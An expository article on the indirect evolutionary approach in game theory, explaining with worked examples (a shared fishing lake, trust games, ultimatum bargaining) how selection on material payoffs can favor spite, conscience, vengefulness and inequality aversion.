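# The indirect evolution of preferences: when selection on payoffs favors agents who pursue something else

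## How selection can act on preferences instead of actions

The indirect evolutionary approach is a method in economics and game theory for working out which preferences survive when agents act on their preferences but multiply according to their payoffs. It tests an old defense of the assumption that firms and people maximize. In the early 1950s, Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that economists may treat firms as profit maximizers even if no manager calculates marginal cost, because more profitable rivals drive out firms that behave otherwise. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) restates this argument, noting that the surviving firms need not aim at profit or know their own costs.

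In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that firms survive by making positive profits, not necessarily by maximizing them. To make those profits, a firm only has to be better than its actual rivals, so a poorly run firm can last until a better one appears. To show that survivors may simply have been lucky, he imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with gas stations on only one road. Eventually only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight they never had. The indirect evolutionary approach raises a different problem. Even when a perfect maximizer does compete, it may earn less than an agent who pursues something else.

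In this literature, selection can work through imitation or growth as well as through birth and death. Alchian likened imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Heifetz and colleagues allow three interpretations of their model. Successful agents may have more descendants, who acquire their preferences through genes or upbringing; other people may copy them more often; or they may take part in a larger share of all dealings, much as a growing firm gains market share.

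### Two speeds

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the method in 1992, using two quantities where ordinary economics has one. An agent's material payoff, or fitness, is what the agent earns, and it determines how fast the agent's type spreads. Subjective utility is what the agent tries to maximize when it acts. Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt make the same distinction in *From Teleology to Evolution*, where the subjective payoff determines choice and the objective payoff determines selection. A payoff maximizer is an agent for whom the two coincide. Any gap between them is a distortion, whether it comes from a motive (spite, altruism, a taste for fairness) or from a mistaken belief such as overconfidence.

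In *When will payoff maximization survive?*, Güth and Peleg (2001) describe the analysis as two steps. The analyst first takes preferences as given and works out what the two players will do for every possible pairing of preferences. The analyst then calculates the material payoffs from that behavior, which gives a second game whose "moves" are the preferences themselves. In this second game, each agent simply has a preference, rather than choosing one, and earns a high or low material payoff as a result.

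The two steps rest on the assumption that behavior adapts faster than preferences do, which Alger and Weibull (2018) give as the usual interpretation in their survey, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*. People who deal with each other quickly settle into a pattern of behavior, while the mix of preferences in the population shifts slowly in response to the payoffs people earn from these patterns.

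Ordinary evolutionary game theory models only the slow process of selection. An agent inherits an action, or a fixed rule for acting, and plays it against every opponent. Güth and Peleg think this is sensible for plants but unworkable for more developed species, which face too many different choice problems to inherit an answer to each. An animal that inherits a goal and some ability to read its situation doesn't need a separate inherited answer for every problem. Berninghaus and colleagues accordingly place the indirect approach in the middle of a range that runs from agents rationally choosing everything, even their own dispositions, to blind evolution determining everything without any deliberation.

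### Two people fishing one lake

An example from Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, is small enough to carry most of the vocabulary. Two people fish the same lake, and each decides how much effort to put in. Someone who puts in effort x while the other puts in y earns a material payoff of

(10 − y/2)x − x².

The other's fishing thins the stock, so each unit of y lowers the return on x.

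A best reply is the action that best serves an agent's goal, given what the other agent does. For a payoff maximizer on this lake, the best reply to an effort of y is 5 − y/4. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's action is a best reply to the other's, so neither would gain by changing action alone. Two payoff maximizers have exactly one equilibrium, in which both put in 4 and each earns 16. The efficient outcome is the common effort that pays most when both adopt it. Here that effort is 3⅓, and each would earn 16.67. But the best reply to 3⅓ is about 4.17, so neither would stay there.

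Efforts on this lake are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one player does more, the other wants to do less. (With strategic complements, as in teamwork, more effort from one makes the other want to add more.)

Now suppose one of the two fishers is spiteful, so his subjective utility is his own material payoff minus half of the other's. The other still maximizes his own payoff and knows the spiteful fisher's utility. The spiteful fisher has an extra reason to fish harder, because doing so hurts the other. In the new equilibrium, he puts in 4.52 and the payoff maximizer puts in 3.87. The payoff maximizer's earnings fall to 14.98, while the spiteful fisher earns 16.02, slightly more than the 16 he would have earned by maximizing his own payoff.

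A distortion changes an agent's earnings in two ways. The direct effect comes from the change in his own action. In the lake example, an effort of 4.52 would have earned him 15.73, a loss of 0.27, if his neighbor had kept her effort at 4. The indirect effect comes from the neighbor's response. She cuts her effort from 4 to 3.87, which leaves more fish for him and adds 0.29 to his earnings.

The margin is thin because the spite is strong. A milder spite that raised his effort only to 4.1 would lower his payoff by about 0.01 directly and raise it by about 0.05 through the neighbor's response. The payoff curve is almost flat near the best reply, so a small departure barely lowers his payoff, while the neighbor's response shrinks only in proportion to the departure. Heifetz and colleagues use this asymmetry to prove that in almost every game with continuously adjustable actions and visible preferences,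 and for almost every family of distortions, some nonzero amount of the distortion benefits its owner. If each person's effort on the lake raised the return on the other's, a little altruism would help its owner in the same way, since working harder would lead the neighbor to work harder too.

### Invasion

The standard test of whether such an advantage spreads is a thought experiment. In a large population, almost everyone has one preference (the residents) and a few agents have another (the mutants). Agents meet in random pairs, and each pair plays an equilibrium given its members' preferences. The mutants invade if, while still rare, they earn more on average than the residents.

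Alger and Weibull call a preference evolutionarily stable against a mutant if, whenever the mutants' share is small enough, the residents earn strictly more than the mutants in every equilibrium the mixed population might play. A preference is unstable if some mutant, however rare, earns more than the residents in at least one equilibrium. Some preferences are therefore neither stable nor unstable.

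On the lake, a rare spiteful mutant nearly always meets payoff maximizers and earns 16.02, while payoff maximizers nearly always meet each other and earn 16. The spiteful type therefore invades, but it does not take over. When two spiteful fishers meet, each puts in 4.44 and earns 14.81, less than the 14.98 that a payoff maximizer earns against a spiteful partner. These meetings become more common as spite spreads, and the spiteful type loses its advantage once it makes up about 13 percent of the population. At this degree of spite, the two types end up coexisting.

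That last step needs a rule for how shares change over time. Most results assume only that the process is payoff-monotonic, meaning that a type with a higher average material payoff always grows faster than a type with a lower one. The condition doesn't specify how much faster or by what mechanism, so one theorem can cover births, copying and market share. Heifetz and colleagues prove that in almost every game of the kind they study, no payoff-monotonic process that meets some technical regularity conditions leads to a population made up only of payoff maximizers.

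The same extra fishing fails if agents inherit actions instead of goals. Suppose everyone in a population has a fixed effort of 4, and a mutant appears with a fixed effort of 4.52. The residents cannot respond to the mutant, so it earns 15.73 against their 16 and dies out. An evolutionarily stable action is always a Nash equilibrium action of the game in material payoffs. Alger and Weibull point out that a population playing such an action therefore can't be told apart from a population of deliberate payoff maximizers. The "as if" argument holds up reasonably well when actions evolve, but it fails on the lake because a goal evolves there and other people adjust to it.

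### Why it can pay to be bound

The economist Thomas Schelling had described the mechanism decades earlier, without reference to evolution. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In his example, a man wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He can't convince the seller that $16,000 is his limit, because the seller knows he would pay more. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Even a price of $16,001 would then cost him $21,001 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so he really would refuse to go higher. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept it.

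The buyer's bet made some of his own options worse, and it helped him only because the seller knew about it and adjusted. Schelling also saw that the tactic is risky, because two people may commit to incompatible positions and then fail to make a sale. Two spiteful fishers with payoffs of 14.81 each face a milder version of this problem.

A preference can bind an agent just as the bet does. Once his neighbor has cut back to 3.87, the spiteful fisher could raise his earnings from 16.02 to 16.26 by easing off to about 4.03. He doesn't, because he doesn't want to. If his neighbor had expected him to ease off, she would not have cut back so far. This is commitment in the sense the later literature uses, where an agent is bound, and others know it is bound, to act in a way that may not maximize its payoff at the time.

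Several economists had suggested that tastes and emotions might serve this purpose before Güth and Yaari gave the idea a formal method. Alger and Weibull list Gary Becker, Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank among the pioneers. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, used the example of blushing. A blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but a person gains a lot from being known as a blusher when a deal depends on trust.

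Schelling's buyer places his bet deliberately, but Güth and Peleg stress that the indirect approach needs no such planner, since no agent has to be aware of the evolutionary forces at work. The spiteful fisher dislikes his neighbor's success and isn't trying to frighten anyone, but people with that dislike happen to earn slightly more.

### Where the old claim still holds

Güth and Peleg also worked out when the advantage disappears. If players know each other's preferences, payoff maximization can be evolutionarily stable only if, at least for small changes around it, either an agent's success does not depend on what the other does or the other's behavior does not respond to the agent's preferences. Either condition removes the indirect effect of pursuing something else and leaves only the direct effect, which is a loss. Their examples of the first condition are two isolated monopolists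 and a competitive market in which no single rival's behavior matters to a seller. Alchian and Friedman's claim is therefore safest in competitive markets, where they made it, and much less safe for a few firms that watch each other or for two people sharing a lake.

The argument so far assumes that agents always play a Nash equilibrium of their subjective preferences. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* objects that this assumption, which is usual in models of this type, artificially narrows the strategies agents might use. The lake example shows why that could matter. Spite is an advantage there only because the payoff maximizer responds by fishing less. Suppose she kept to 4 instead, and the spiteful fisher knew it. His best reply would be 4.5, which earns him 15.75, less than the 16 that ordinary residents earn from each other. She would earn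 15.00, slightly more than the 14.98 she gets by fishing less. The equilibrium assumption excludes her strategy because 4 is not a payoff maximizer's best reply to 4.5, but it is hard to see why selection would eliminate it.

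## Trust: a disposition to keep one's word

In the lake example, spite raised an agent's earnings by 0.02 and lowered the neighbor's by about 1. Other distortions can raise an agent's earnings far more and leave both sides better off. The usual example is a conscience in someone whom others must decide whether to trust.

Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000) use a two-player game in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*. The first mover either trusts the second or doesn't. If he doesn't, each earns s. If he does, the second mover can reward his trust, which gives each of them r, or exploit it, which gives her 1 and him 0. The payoffs satisfy 0 < s < r < 1, so both earn more from rewarded trust than from no trust, but she earns the most by exploiting him. A lender and a borrower are in roughly this position when no court can enforce the loan.

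If both players are payoff maximizers and know it, we can find the outcome by reasoning backward from the last move. If he trusts her, she exploits him, because that gives her 1 instead of r. He foresees this and stays out, because staying out gives him s and trusting her would give him 0. Each gets s, although both could have had r. With r = 0.6 and s = 0.3, each gets half of what was possible.

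A bare promise doesn't help her, because she would have the same reason to break it, but an enforceable contract would help for the same reason that the bet helped Schelling's buyer. Güth and colleagues study what can replace a contract when there isn't one.

### A conscience as a number

The model adds a number m to the second mover's subjective utility from exploiting, so she values exploitation at 1 + m but still earns 1 from it. A negative m represents an internal penalty, such as guilt. She rewards trust if 1 + m < r, or equivalently if m < r − 1. In the example, her guilt must exceed 0.4.

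Guilt worth 0.3 makes her no more trustworthy than no guilt at all. In the lake example, even a slight distortion changed behavior a little, but here guilt has no effect until it passes the threshold, and any more beyond that changes nothing. The analysis therefore needs only two types, trustworthy and untrustworthy.

Suppose first that everyone can see which type a person is. First movers trust the trustworthy, who earn 0.6 as second movers, and avoid the untrustworthy, who earn 0.3. A trustworthy second mover gives up 0.4 each time she declines to exploit a first mover, but without her conscience she would not have been trusted and would never have had the chance. Her whole gain from having a conscience is therefore indirect, through its effect on what first movers do.

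Now suppose that nobody can see anyone's type, and people know only the share q of trustworthy agents in the population. A first mover who trusts a stranger expects to earn qr, so he trusts if q is greater than s/r, which is one half in the example. Above one half, everyone trusts everyone. Exploiters then earn 1 and trustworthy agents earn 0.6, so the trustworthy share falls. Below one half, nobody trusts anybody and both types earn 0.3, so selection favors neither. If first movers occasionally trust someone by mistake, exploiters gain more from these mistakes than trustworthy agents do, and the trustworthy share falls toward zero.

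### When it pays to check

Real people are usually somewhere between these extremes, and finding out about a partner takes effort. Güth and colleagues therefore let the ability to detect types evolve alongside the conscience. An informed agent always learns the second mover's type, but its payoff is reduced by C in every round. An uninformed agent avoids this reduction but knows only q. Pairings and the order of moves are random.

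Information matters only when a player moves first, and a conscience only when a player moves second, so the analysis can track the informed share, p, and the trustworthy share, q, separately.

An informed first mover earns r when he meets a trustworthy partner and s when he meets an untrustworthy one, whom he avoids. After costs, his average is

qr + (1 − q)s − 2C.

The cost counts double because he pays it in every round but moves first in only half. An uninformed first mover never trusts if q is below s/r, which earns him s, and always trusts if q is above s/r, which earns him qr.

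Below s/r, information is useful for finding the few partners worth trusting. Each of them is worth r − s more than staying out, so checking pays if q(r − s) is greater than 2C. Above s/r, it is useful for avoiding the few exploiters, which saves s each time, so checking pays if (1 − q)s is greater than 2C. Together, the informed gain on the uninformed when

2C/(r − s) < q < 1 − 2C/s.

With C = 0.03, this range runs from 0.2 to 0.8. Checking is not worthwhile when nearly everyone is honest or nearly everyone is a cheat. It is most valuable at q = 0.5, where the informed earn 0.39 as first movers and the uninformed earn 0.30. The range narrows as C rises, and in this example it disappears once C reaches 0.075. Above that value the informed decline at every q, and once they are gone nothing protects the trustworthy.

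### When it pays to be trustworthy

When q is below s/r, only informed first movers trust, and they trust only the trustworthy. A trustworthy second mover earns pr + (1 − p)s and an untrustworthy one earns s, so trustworthiness spreads as long as some agents are informed.

Above s/r, the uninformed trust everybody. A trustworthy second mover now always earns r. An exploiter earns s from the informed, who avoid her, and 1 from the uninformed, for an average of ps + (1 − p). Trustworthiness gains only if

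p > (1 − r)/(1 − s),

which is 0.4/0.7, or about 57 percent. Widespread trust makes exploitation more profitable, so it takes a majority of careful people to keep the exploiters from gaining.

| Trustworthy share (q) | Informed agents | Trustworthy agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | lose ground | gain if anyone is informed |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | gain | gain if anyone is informed |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | gain | gain only if more than 57% are informed |
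| Above 0.8 | lose ground | gain only if more than 57% are informed |

The first row illustrates how trust could get started when only 10 percent of the population is trustworthy and 5 percent is informed. As first movers, the informed earn 0.27, less than the 0.30 they would get by staying ignorant and trusting no one. But their checking raises the earnings of trustworthy second movers to 0.315, compared with 0.30 for the rest. Güth and colleagues use the term "zealots" for people who insist on knowing their partners' character even when it isn't profitable, and suggest that nosiness "may not be such a bad thing altogether." If the zealots last until the trustworthy share passes 20 percent, checking becomes profitable. Mistakes can prevent this, because exploiters profit from people who trust by accident, and that profit may outweigh the small advantage that zealots give the trustworthy.

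### Why the population circles

Above s/r there is one combination at which neither share changes, with 57 percent informed and 80 percent trustworthy. The population doesn't settle there.

Suppose the population starts with 57 percent informed and 90 percent trustworthy. Exploiters are so rare that checking lowers the checker's payoff, so the informed share falls. Once it is below 57 percent, exploiters earn more than the trustworthy, and the trustworthy share falls too. When that share drops below 80 percent, checking raises the checker's payoff again, and the informed share recovers. Once the informed share passes 57 percent, the trustworthy earn more than exploiters, so their share climbs back above 80 percent and the sequence starts over.

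Güth and colleagues assume that each share grows in proportion to the payoff advantage of its type. Above s/r, with k and h as the speeds of the two processes, this gives

rate of change of p = k(s − 2C − sq)

rate of change of q = h((1 − s)p − (1 − r)).

p and q each change at a rate that depends only on the other, so neither share damps its own movement. When the trustworthy share returns to 80 percent, the informed share is farthest from 57 percent, so the trustworthy share is changing fastest and overshoots. The solutions are sine and cosine waves, and the population moves around an ellipse, taking 2π/√(khs(1 − s)) units of time per lap. A wide swing can bring the trustworthy share down only to one half, because below that point the uninformed stop trusting and the trustworthy share rises again.

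The rest point is stable, because a population that starts near it stays near it, but it isn't asymptotically stable, because the population doesn't return to it after a small push. An appendix to the paper shows that the cycle doesn't depend on strict proportionality and persists under a much wider class of growth rules, including ones that slow down near the edges.

The result depends on agents inheriting their inquisitiveness. In earlier work, Güth and Kliemt had let players decide whether to buy information, and a mixed population could become stable. The example suggests that choice stabilizes the mix because everyone checks when the trustworthy share is slightly below 0.8 and nobody checks when it is slightly above, so any departure corrects itself. Inherited habits of checking change too slowly to correct departures this way, and they overshoot.

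A population in which everyone is trustworthy cannot last in either version. Berninghaus and colleagues reach the same conclusion even for agents who choose their own conscience. If all of them chose to be trustworthy, nobody would pay to find out who is trustworthy, so anyone could become an exploiter without fear of detection.

### Detectors that make mistakes

Perfect detection is a strong assumption, so Güth and colleagues also study a signal that is right more than half the time but not always. The circling still occurs, but the conditions for trust are harder to meet.

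If the signal in the same example is 80 percent accurate for both types, their formulas imply that checking is worthwhile only while the trustworthy share is between 0.4 and 0.6, instead of between 0.2 and 0.8. Above a share of one half, the trustworthy share grows only if more than 80 percent of the population is informed, instead of 57 percent. The rest point moves to 60 percent trustworthy and 80 percent informed, so there is less honesty and considerably more checking.

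Noise also creates a new trap. If the trustworthy share is only 0.1, a partner with a favorable signal is still trustworthy only 31 percent of the time, because most favorable signals are then errors about cheats. Trusting requires a probability above 50 percent, so even an informed agent ignores the signal and trusts no one. Zealots do not help. In the example, a population with a trustworthy share below 0.2 never recovers.

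In this example, trustworthiness can't gain at all if the signal is less than 70 percent accurate. The trustworthy then lose so much from false alarms, and the exploiters gain so much from false clearances, that exploiters do better even if everyone is informed. Two people meeting once may well judge each other less accurately than that. Long acquaintance or a detective service, both of which Güth and colleagues count as detection technologies, could be more accurate, but at a higher C.

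### Frank's conscience with visible signs

The trust model assumes that there is something to detect. The blush in Frank's example suggests that it might be a visible sign of conscience, and even a self-interested person might want a conscience because it can show.

*The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (Koliofotis, 2021) sets out Frank's model. Pairs of people enter a joint venture in which each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. Honest people refrain from cheating even when nobody could punish them. Each person also shows outward signs of character in posture, breathing or facial muscles, and these signs vary in strength from person to person. Honest people who can read the signs can look for other honest people to work with, although reading them reduces their payoff.

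In the trust game, Güth and colleagues match agents at random, so a trustworthy agent benefits from her conscience only when her partner decides to trust her. Frank's honest people can also benefit by finding each other. Both partners in his venture need a conscience, whereas the first mover in the trust game needs only good information and self-interest.

Frank developed the psychology in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In Collins's summary (*Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, 2012), guilt keeps people from cheating when a cool calculation favors it, and anger drives them to punish a cheat when the same calculation favors letting the matter go. Guilt thus backs up promises, and anger backs up threats. The 0.4 that the second mover needs in the trust game measures how strong her guilt has to be.

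Frank also suggested how the visible signs could have arisen before anyone was reading them. According to Koliofotis, he proposed that moral emotions may first have helped people control their impulses, so that they could give up something now for a larger benefit later. The emotions happened to have physical effects, and selection began to refine these effects as signals only after other people had learned what they meant.

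The weak point of Frank's 1987 model is that it leaves out mimics, dishonest people with honest signs. Critics noted that the model contains only honest people with honest signs and dishonest people with dishonest signs, and that mimics would drive out honesty. Koliofotis replies on Frank's behalf that a single emotion causes both the conduct and the sign. If sympathy makes a person cooperate and also shows in her face, a mutation that removes the sympathy also removes the expression. That answer works as long as evolution can't give a person separate control over her face. Koliofotis argues that the conduct and the sign probably share a mechanism, since evolution tends to modify what is already there, but he leaves open the empirical question of which emotions have signs that others can read.

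### Commitment as a source of moral motives

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) claim more for Frank's idea in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*. Most research on the evolution of cooperation asks why people cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and usually answers that they are related, will meet again, or can choose their partners. Akdeniz and van Veelen think human morality is better understood through games played in sequence, like the trust game. In such games, a person can lose by acting decently and still gain from being disposed to do so.

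In their own trust game, the first mover has 3 euros and can keep them or send them to the second mover. Any money sent doubles on the way, and the second mover then decides how much to return. If the first mover sends the 3 euros and she returns 4 of the 6, he ends up with 4 instead of 3 and she ends up with 2 instead of 0. She loses 4 euros by returning them, but he would not have sent anything if he had expected her to keep it all.

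Akdeniz and van Veelen apply the same reasoning to friendship. Suppose two people each have either good luck, worth 3, or bad luck, worth 0, and that when only one of them is lucky, she can share so that both have 2. The lucky one always does better by keeping her 3. But if each independently has a 50% chance of good luck, two friends who are committed to sharing average 1.75 each, while two who never share average 1.5. Each therefore has a reason to care whether the other's affection is genuine, because a fair-weather friend would accept a share when unlucky but keep the 3 when lucky. They suggest that this is why people value sincerity so much, and why they say "you would have done the same for me" to friends who have never had the chance.

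Some of the laboratory evidence fits commitment better than plain generosity. James Cox compared second movers in a trust game with people who had the same sums to divide but whose partner had played no part in providing them. Both groups gave some money away, but the second movers gave significantly more. General altruism would have led both groups to give the same amount. In another experiment, by Ellingsen and Johannesson, one player could invest 60 kronor, which grew to 100, and the other proposed how to divide the 100. When the proposers could make promises beforehand, more people invested, and the proposers kept their word. Frank had suggested that a promise can activate the commitment.

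These results are weaker evidence about how the disposition evolved. A habit of returning favors, learned from dealing with people one will meet again, would also produce the gap that Cox found. Akdeniz and van Veelen answer that people are good at judging whether a game will probably continue, so it would be odd if they mistook a single meeting for the first of many. They also point out that other apes live in groups and meet repeatedly without developing anything like human morality. Humans, on their account, make a living from joint plans that take time to produce benefits, and these leave far more room for betrayal.

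Akdeniz and van Veelen acknowledge that they haven't explained how commitment could evolve when a person who only seems committed would do better than one who is. They propose to set that problem aside and look at how people behave. Since people do return money in trust experiments, they conclude that evolution must have found some way to make commitment possible. But most of these experiments keep the players anonymous, so they can measure how much money a conscience costs but not how much it earns.

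An experiment by the economist Paul Seabright and his colleagues comes closer to testing that. Second movers recorded short videos, which first movers watched before deciding whether to send money. People whose smiles raters judged more genuine attracted more trust and also returned more, so the smiles helped predict who would repay. An increase of one standard deviation in how genuine a smile looked was associated with about $1.30 more for the sender over the two trials. Smiles were also more convincing when the second mover had more money at stake, so effort accounts for at least part of how trustworthy a face looks.

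## Ultimatum bargaining: a taste for rejecting unfair offers

Economists have studied Frank's other emotion, the anger that backs up threats, mostly in the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A payoff maximizer accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who expects to meet one offers as little as he can.

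In experiments, many proposers offer far more than the minimum, and many responders reject low offers. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, cite figures that Harrison and McCabe compiled from three earlier experiments, in which 43 percent of proposers offered an equal split and responders rejected more than 52 percent of the offers below a quarter of the total. Small stakes don't seem to be the reason. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2006), in *Reciprocity*, cite experiments in Indonesia and Slovakia where people behaved roughly the same way with sums worth several months' wages. Concern for reputation doesn't explain the pattern either, because it persists when strangers play once and anonymously.

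Adding a dislike of unfair treatment to the responder's utility easily accounts for the rejections. But responders with that dislike give up money when they reject offers, and in these models a preference spreads by earning money. If proposers could see who had the dislike, they would offer those responders more, making the dislike profitable for the same reason as a visible conscience in the trust game. Huck and Oechssler think proposers usually can't see it, since every responder would gain by mimicking a vengeful one. They therefore ask whether vengefulness can spread when nobody can recognize it.

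### A mini-game with hidden types

In their simplified game, the proposer divides a cake of size 2 and can offer either half, which gives each player 1, or a small amount e, which leaves him 2 − e. Selfish responders accept either offer. Vengeful responders get enough extra subjective utility from rejecting e to outweigh the e they lose, so they accept only the equal split. Vengeful agents want fair treatment for themselves but have no wish to treat others fairly, so the taste doesn't affect how they behave as proposers.

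Each of N agents plays everyone else twice, once as proposer and once as responder. Agents know how many of the others are vengeful but not which ones. A proposer therefore makes the small offer as long as selfish responders are common enough that it earns more on average than the larger offer.

Suppose they are, and let n be the number of selfish agents. A vengeful agent earns 2 − e from each of the n selfish responders it meets and nothing as a responder, because it rejects every offer. Averaged over its 2(N − 1) games, its material payoff is

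(2 − e)n / 2(N − 1).

A selfish agent meets only n − 1 other selfish responders, but it also collects e every time it responds. It averages

(2 − e)(n − 1) / 2(N − 1) + e/2.

The vengeful agents' payoff minus the selfish agents' payoff is (2 − eN) / [2(N − 1)], which is positive when N is smaller than 2/e. With e = 0.1, vengefulness spreads in populations of fewer than 20. If 2 agents out of 10 are vengeful, they earn about 0.84 and the selfish earn about 0.79. If 2 out of 40 are vengeful, they earn about 0.93 and the selfish about 0.95.

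In a group of ten, the payoffs change as follows.

| Vengeful agents | Selfish proposers offer | Vengeful proposers offer | Selfish earn | Vengeful earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | – | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Selfish agents switch to fair offers slightly earlier than vengeful ones, since each of them faces one more vengeful responder. Once six of the ten agents are vengeful, everyone offers half and nobody rejects anything. The taste for rejecting unfair offers then neither lowers nor raises its owners' payoffs relative to those of the remaining selfish agents, so the selfish agents, who offer half because they fear rejection, can stay.

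### Why it pays only in small groups

The payoff of the first vengeful agent in a group of ten drops from 1 to 0.95. Proposers can't tell which agent is vengeful, so they treat it no better than before. In the lake example and the trust game, a distorted preference raised an agent's payoff because others responded to it. Here there is no such indirect effect at first, only the direct loss. The vengeful agent gets ahead only because the payoffs of its nine neighbors drop further, to 0.89.

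Over a full round, the vengeful agent rejects one small offer from each neighbor. Each neighbor loses 1.9, and the vengeful agent loses 0.1 per neighbor, or 0.9 in total in a group of 10. In a group of 40, each neighbor still loses 1.9, but the vengeful agent loses 3.9. Its losses grow with the number of neighbors it punishes, while each neighbor is punished only once. The two losses are equal in a group of 20.

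Biologists had already found this effect in a general form. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the usual definition of evolutionary stability to finite populations and showed that a stable player acts partly to lower its competitors' payoffs. This spite is stronger in smaller populations. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, used the result to challenge Friedman's defense of profit maximization. A firm with market power that gives up some profit to hurt its rivals is less likely to survive than if it had maximized profit, but it may still be more likely to survive than they are. Konrad and Morath (2016) found the same effect in take-it-or-leave-it bargaining with incomplete information. In finite populations, stable responders reject offers that are better than their alternative,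 and profitable trades fail. To an observer, this would look like a taste for punishing selfish proposers.

People rarely deal with a whole population, so Huck and Oechssler also divide theirs into groups. Groups grow with the success of their members and split when they reach a maximum size, and occasionally an agent changes type or group at random. To test long-run survival, they ask which behavior would be seen almost all the time if such mutations were extremely rare. When the maximum group size is below 2/e, agents make fair offers almost all the time, no matter how large the population is or how it starts. A single vengeful mutant can make a selfish group fair, but it takes at least two mutations to turn a fair group selfish. When groups can be larger, both fair groups and entirely selfish ones persist.

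Average payoffs fall while a group is changing. Agents average 1 in a settled group, whether it is fair or selfish, but about 0.6 in a group where four of ten members are vengeful. The theorem identifies where the population ends up, but not how long the change takes.

The result also depends on tastes evolving rather than actions. Suppose instead that agents inherit a fixed offer and a fixed rule for responding. In a group where everyone offers half and rejects less, mutants who offer half and accept anything do equally well, because no one makes low offers. These mutants can accumulate by chance until agents who make small offers do better than everyone else. The same drift can happen when tastes evolve, but once too few agents are vengeful, proposers start making small offers again, vengeful proposers first. In a small group, the vengeful then earn more than the selfish and recover. Huck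 and Oechssler admit that assuming everyone knows the group's makeup is demanding, but they expect slightly outdated knowledge to be enough.

A bigger difficulty is the size of the offers. The limit of 2/e means that a taste for rejecting a given share of the cake spreads only in groups smaller than one divided by that share. The limit is 20 people for a 5 percent offer, 10 for a 10 percent offer, and 4 for a 25 percent offer. The mechanism explains why people might refuse very small offers, but in experiments they refuse a fifth of the cake. Huck and Oechssler argue that evolution may have shaped people for life in small groups, and that people keep their tastes in situations where these no longer benefit them. To explain the experimental results, this argument would have to extend from very small offers to larger ones.

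### One temperament for several games

A person who hates being shortchanged presumably hates it in more than one setting. In *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, Güth and Napel (2005) compare single-game studies to a monoculture, where a rare virus that would have no chance in a natural ecosystem may take over. Their agents sometimes play the ultimatum game and sometimes the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say. One number, i, measures how much an agent suffers from inequality in both games and both roles. Agents can see each other's i, so the advantage in this model comes from visible commitment and doesn't require small groups.

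In the dictator game, an aversion to inequality strong enough to produce gifts only lowers an agent's payoff. In the ultimatum game, a responder with a stronger aversion (a higher i) gets better offers because she would reject lower ones, but a proposer with a high i may give away more than he has to. The net effect depends on how discomfort grows with inequality. If each further bit of inequality adds less discomfort than the one before, selection settles at i ≈ 0.35, where agents offer 25 percent in the ultimatum game and give nothing in the dictator game. A proposer with a higher i would jump to offering half in the ultimatum game.

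If each further bit of inequality hurts a proposer more than the one before, the result depends on how often each game is played. With ultimatum games alone, i rises without limit and offers approach one half. When dictator games are also played, i can rise to 1 without reducing earnings, but above 1 dictators start giving money away. Just above 1, each unit of i adds about 0.06 to an agent's average earnings in ultimatum games and subtracts 0.25 in dictator games. Further aversion therefore raises overall earnings only if ultimatum games are about four times as common as dictator games, or 80.5 percent of all encounters. Below that share, the population settles at ultimatum offers of 41 percent and dictator gifts of zero. Above it, both move closer to an equal split. At 85 percent, the formulas imply offers of about 48 percent and gifts of about 29 percent.

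Real behavior lies between these predictions. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) cites an average offer of 41.5 percent across 96 ultimatum studies and an average gift of 28 percent in a review of dictator experiments. With enough ultimatum games to produce the gifts, the model predicts offers that are somewhat too high. With fewer, it gets the offers right but wrongly predicts no gifts. The model's exact percentages matter little, since they depend on the assumed shape of the discomfort.

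Berninghaus and colleagues gave their agents more flexible preferences, with one number for reciprocity, the wish to repay kind or unkind intentions, and another for concern about equal outcomes. They call preferences stable if no mutant earns more against residents than residents earn against each other, and any mutant that earns the same against residents earns no more against other mutants than residents earn against mutants. Selection favors the strongest possible reciprocity and almost no concern for equality. Agents with these preferences split almost equally in the ultimatum game, where the responder can punish a low offer by rejecting it, and keep everything in the dictator game, where the recipient can't respond. The same preferences produce both behaviors because the games differ in whether the other player's intentions matter. If the model forces agents to have some minimum concern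 for equality, a threshold reappears, and dictators share only when ultimatum games make up at least roughly 85 percent of encounters.

A three-player game supports the idea that selection favors concern about one's own disadvantage. Güth and Napel add a third person who receives whatever share the proposer assigns him but can't accept or reject anything. In their model, the proposer and responder each end up with half, and the third person gets nothing. In laboratory versions of this game, the proposer and responder also shared essentially all the money between themselves.

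### Toughness and attachment to one's property

Refusing bad offers is one kind of toughness in bargaining, and other kinds can benefit a bargainer for similar reasons. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, studied people who become tougher when they face an opponent. If the opponent can see this toughness and adjusts to it, some toughness raises a bargainer's material payoff. For a broad class of bargaining procedures, the population evolves to be moderately tough.

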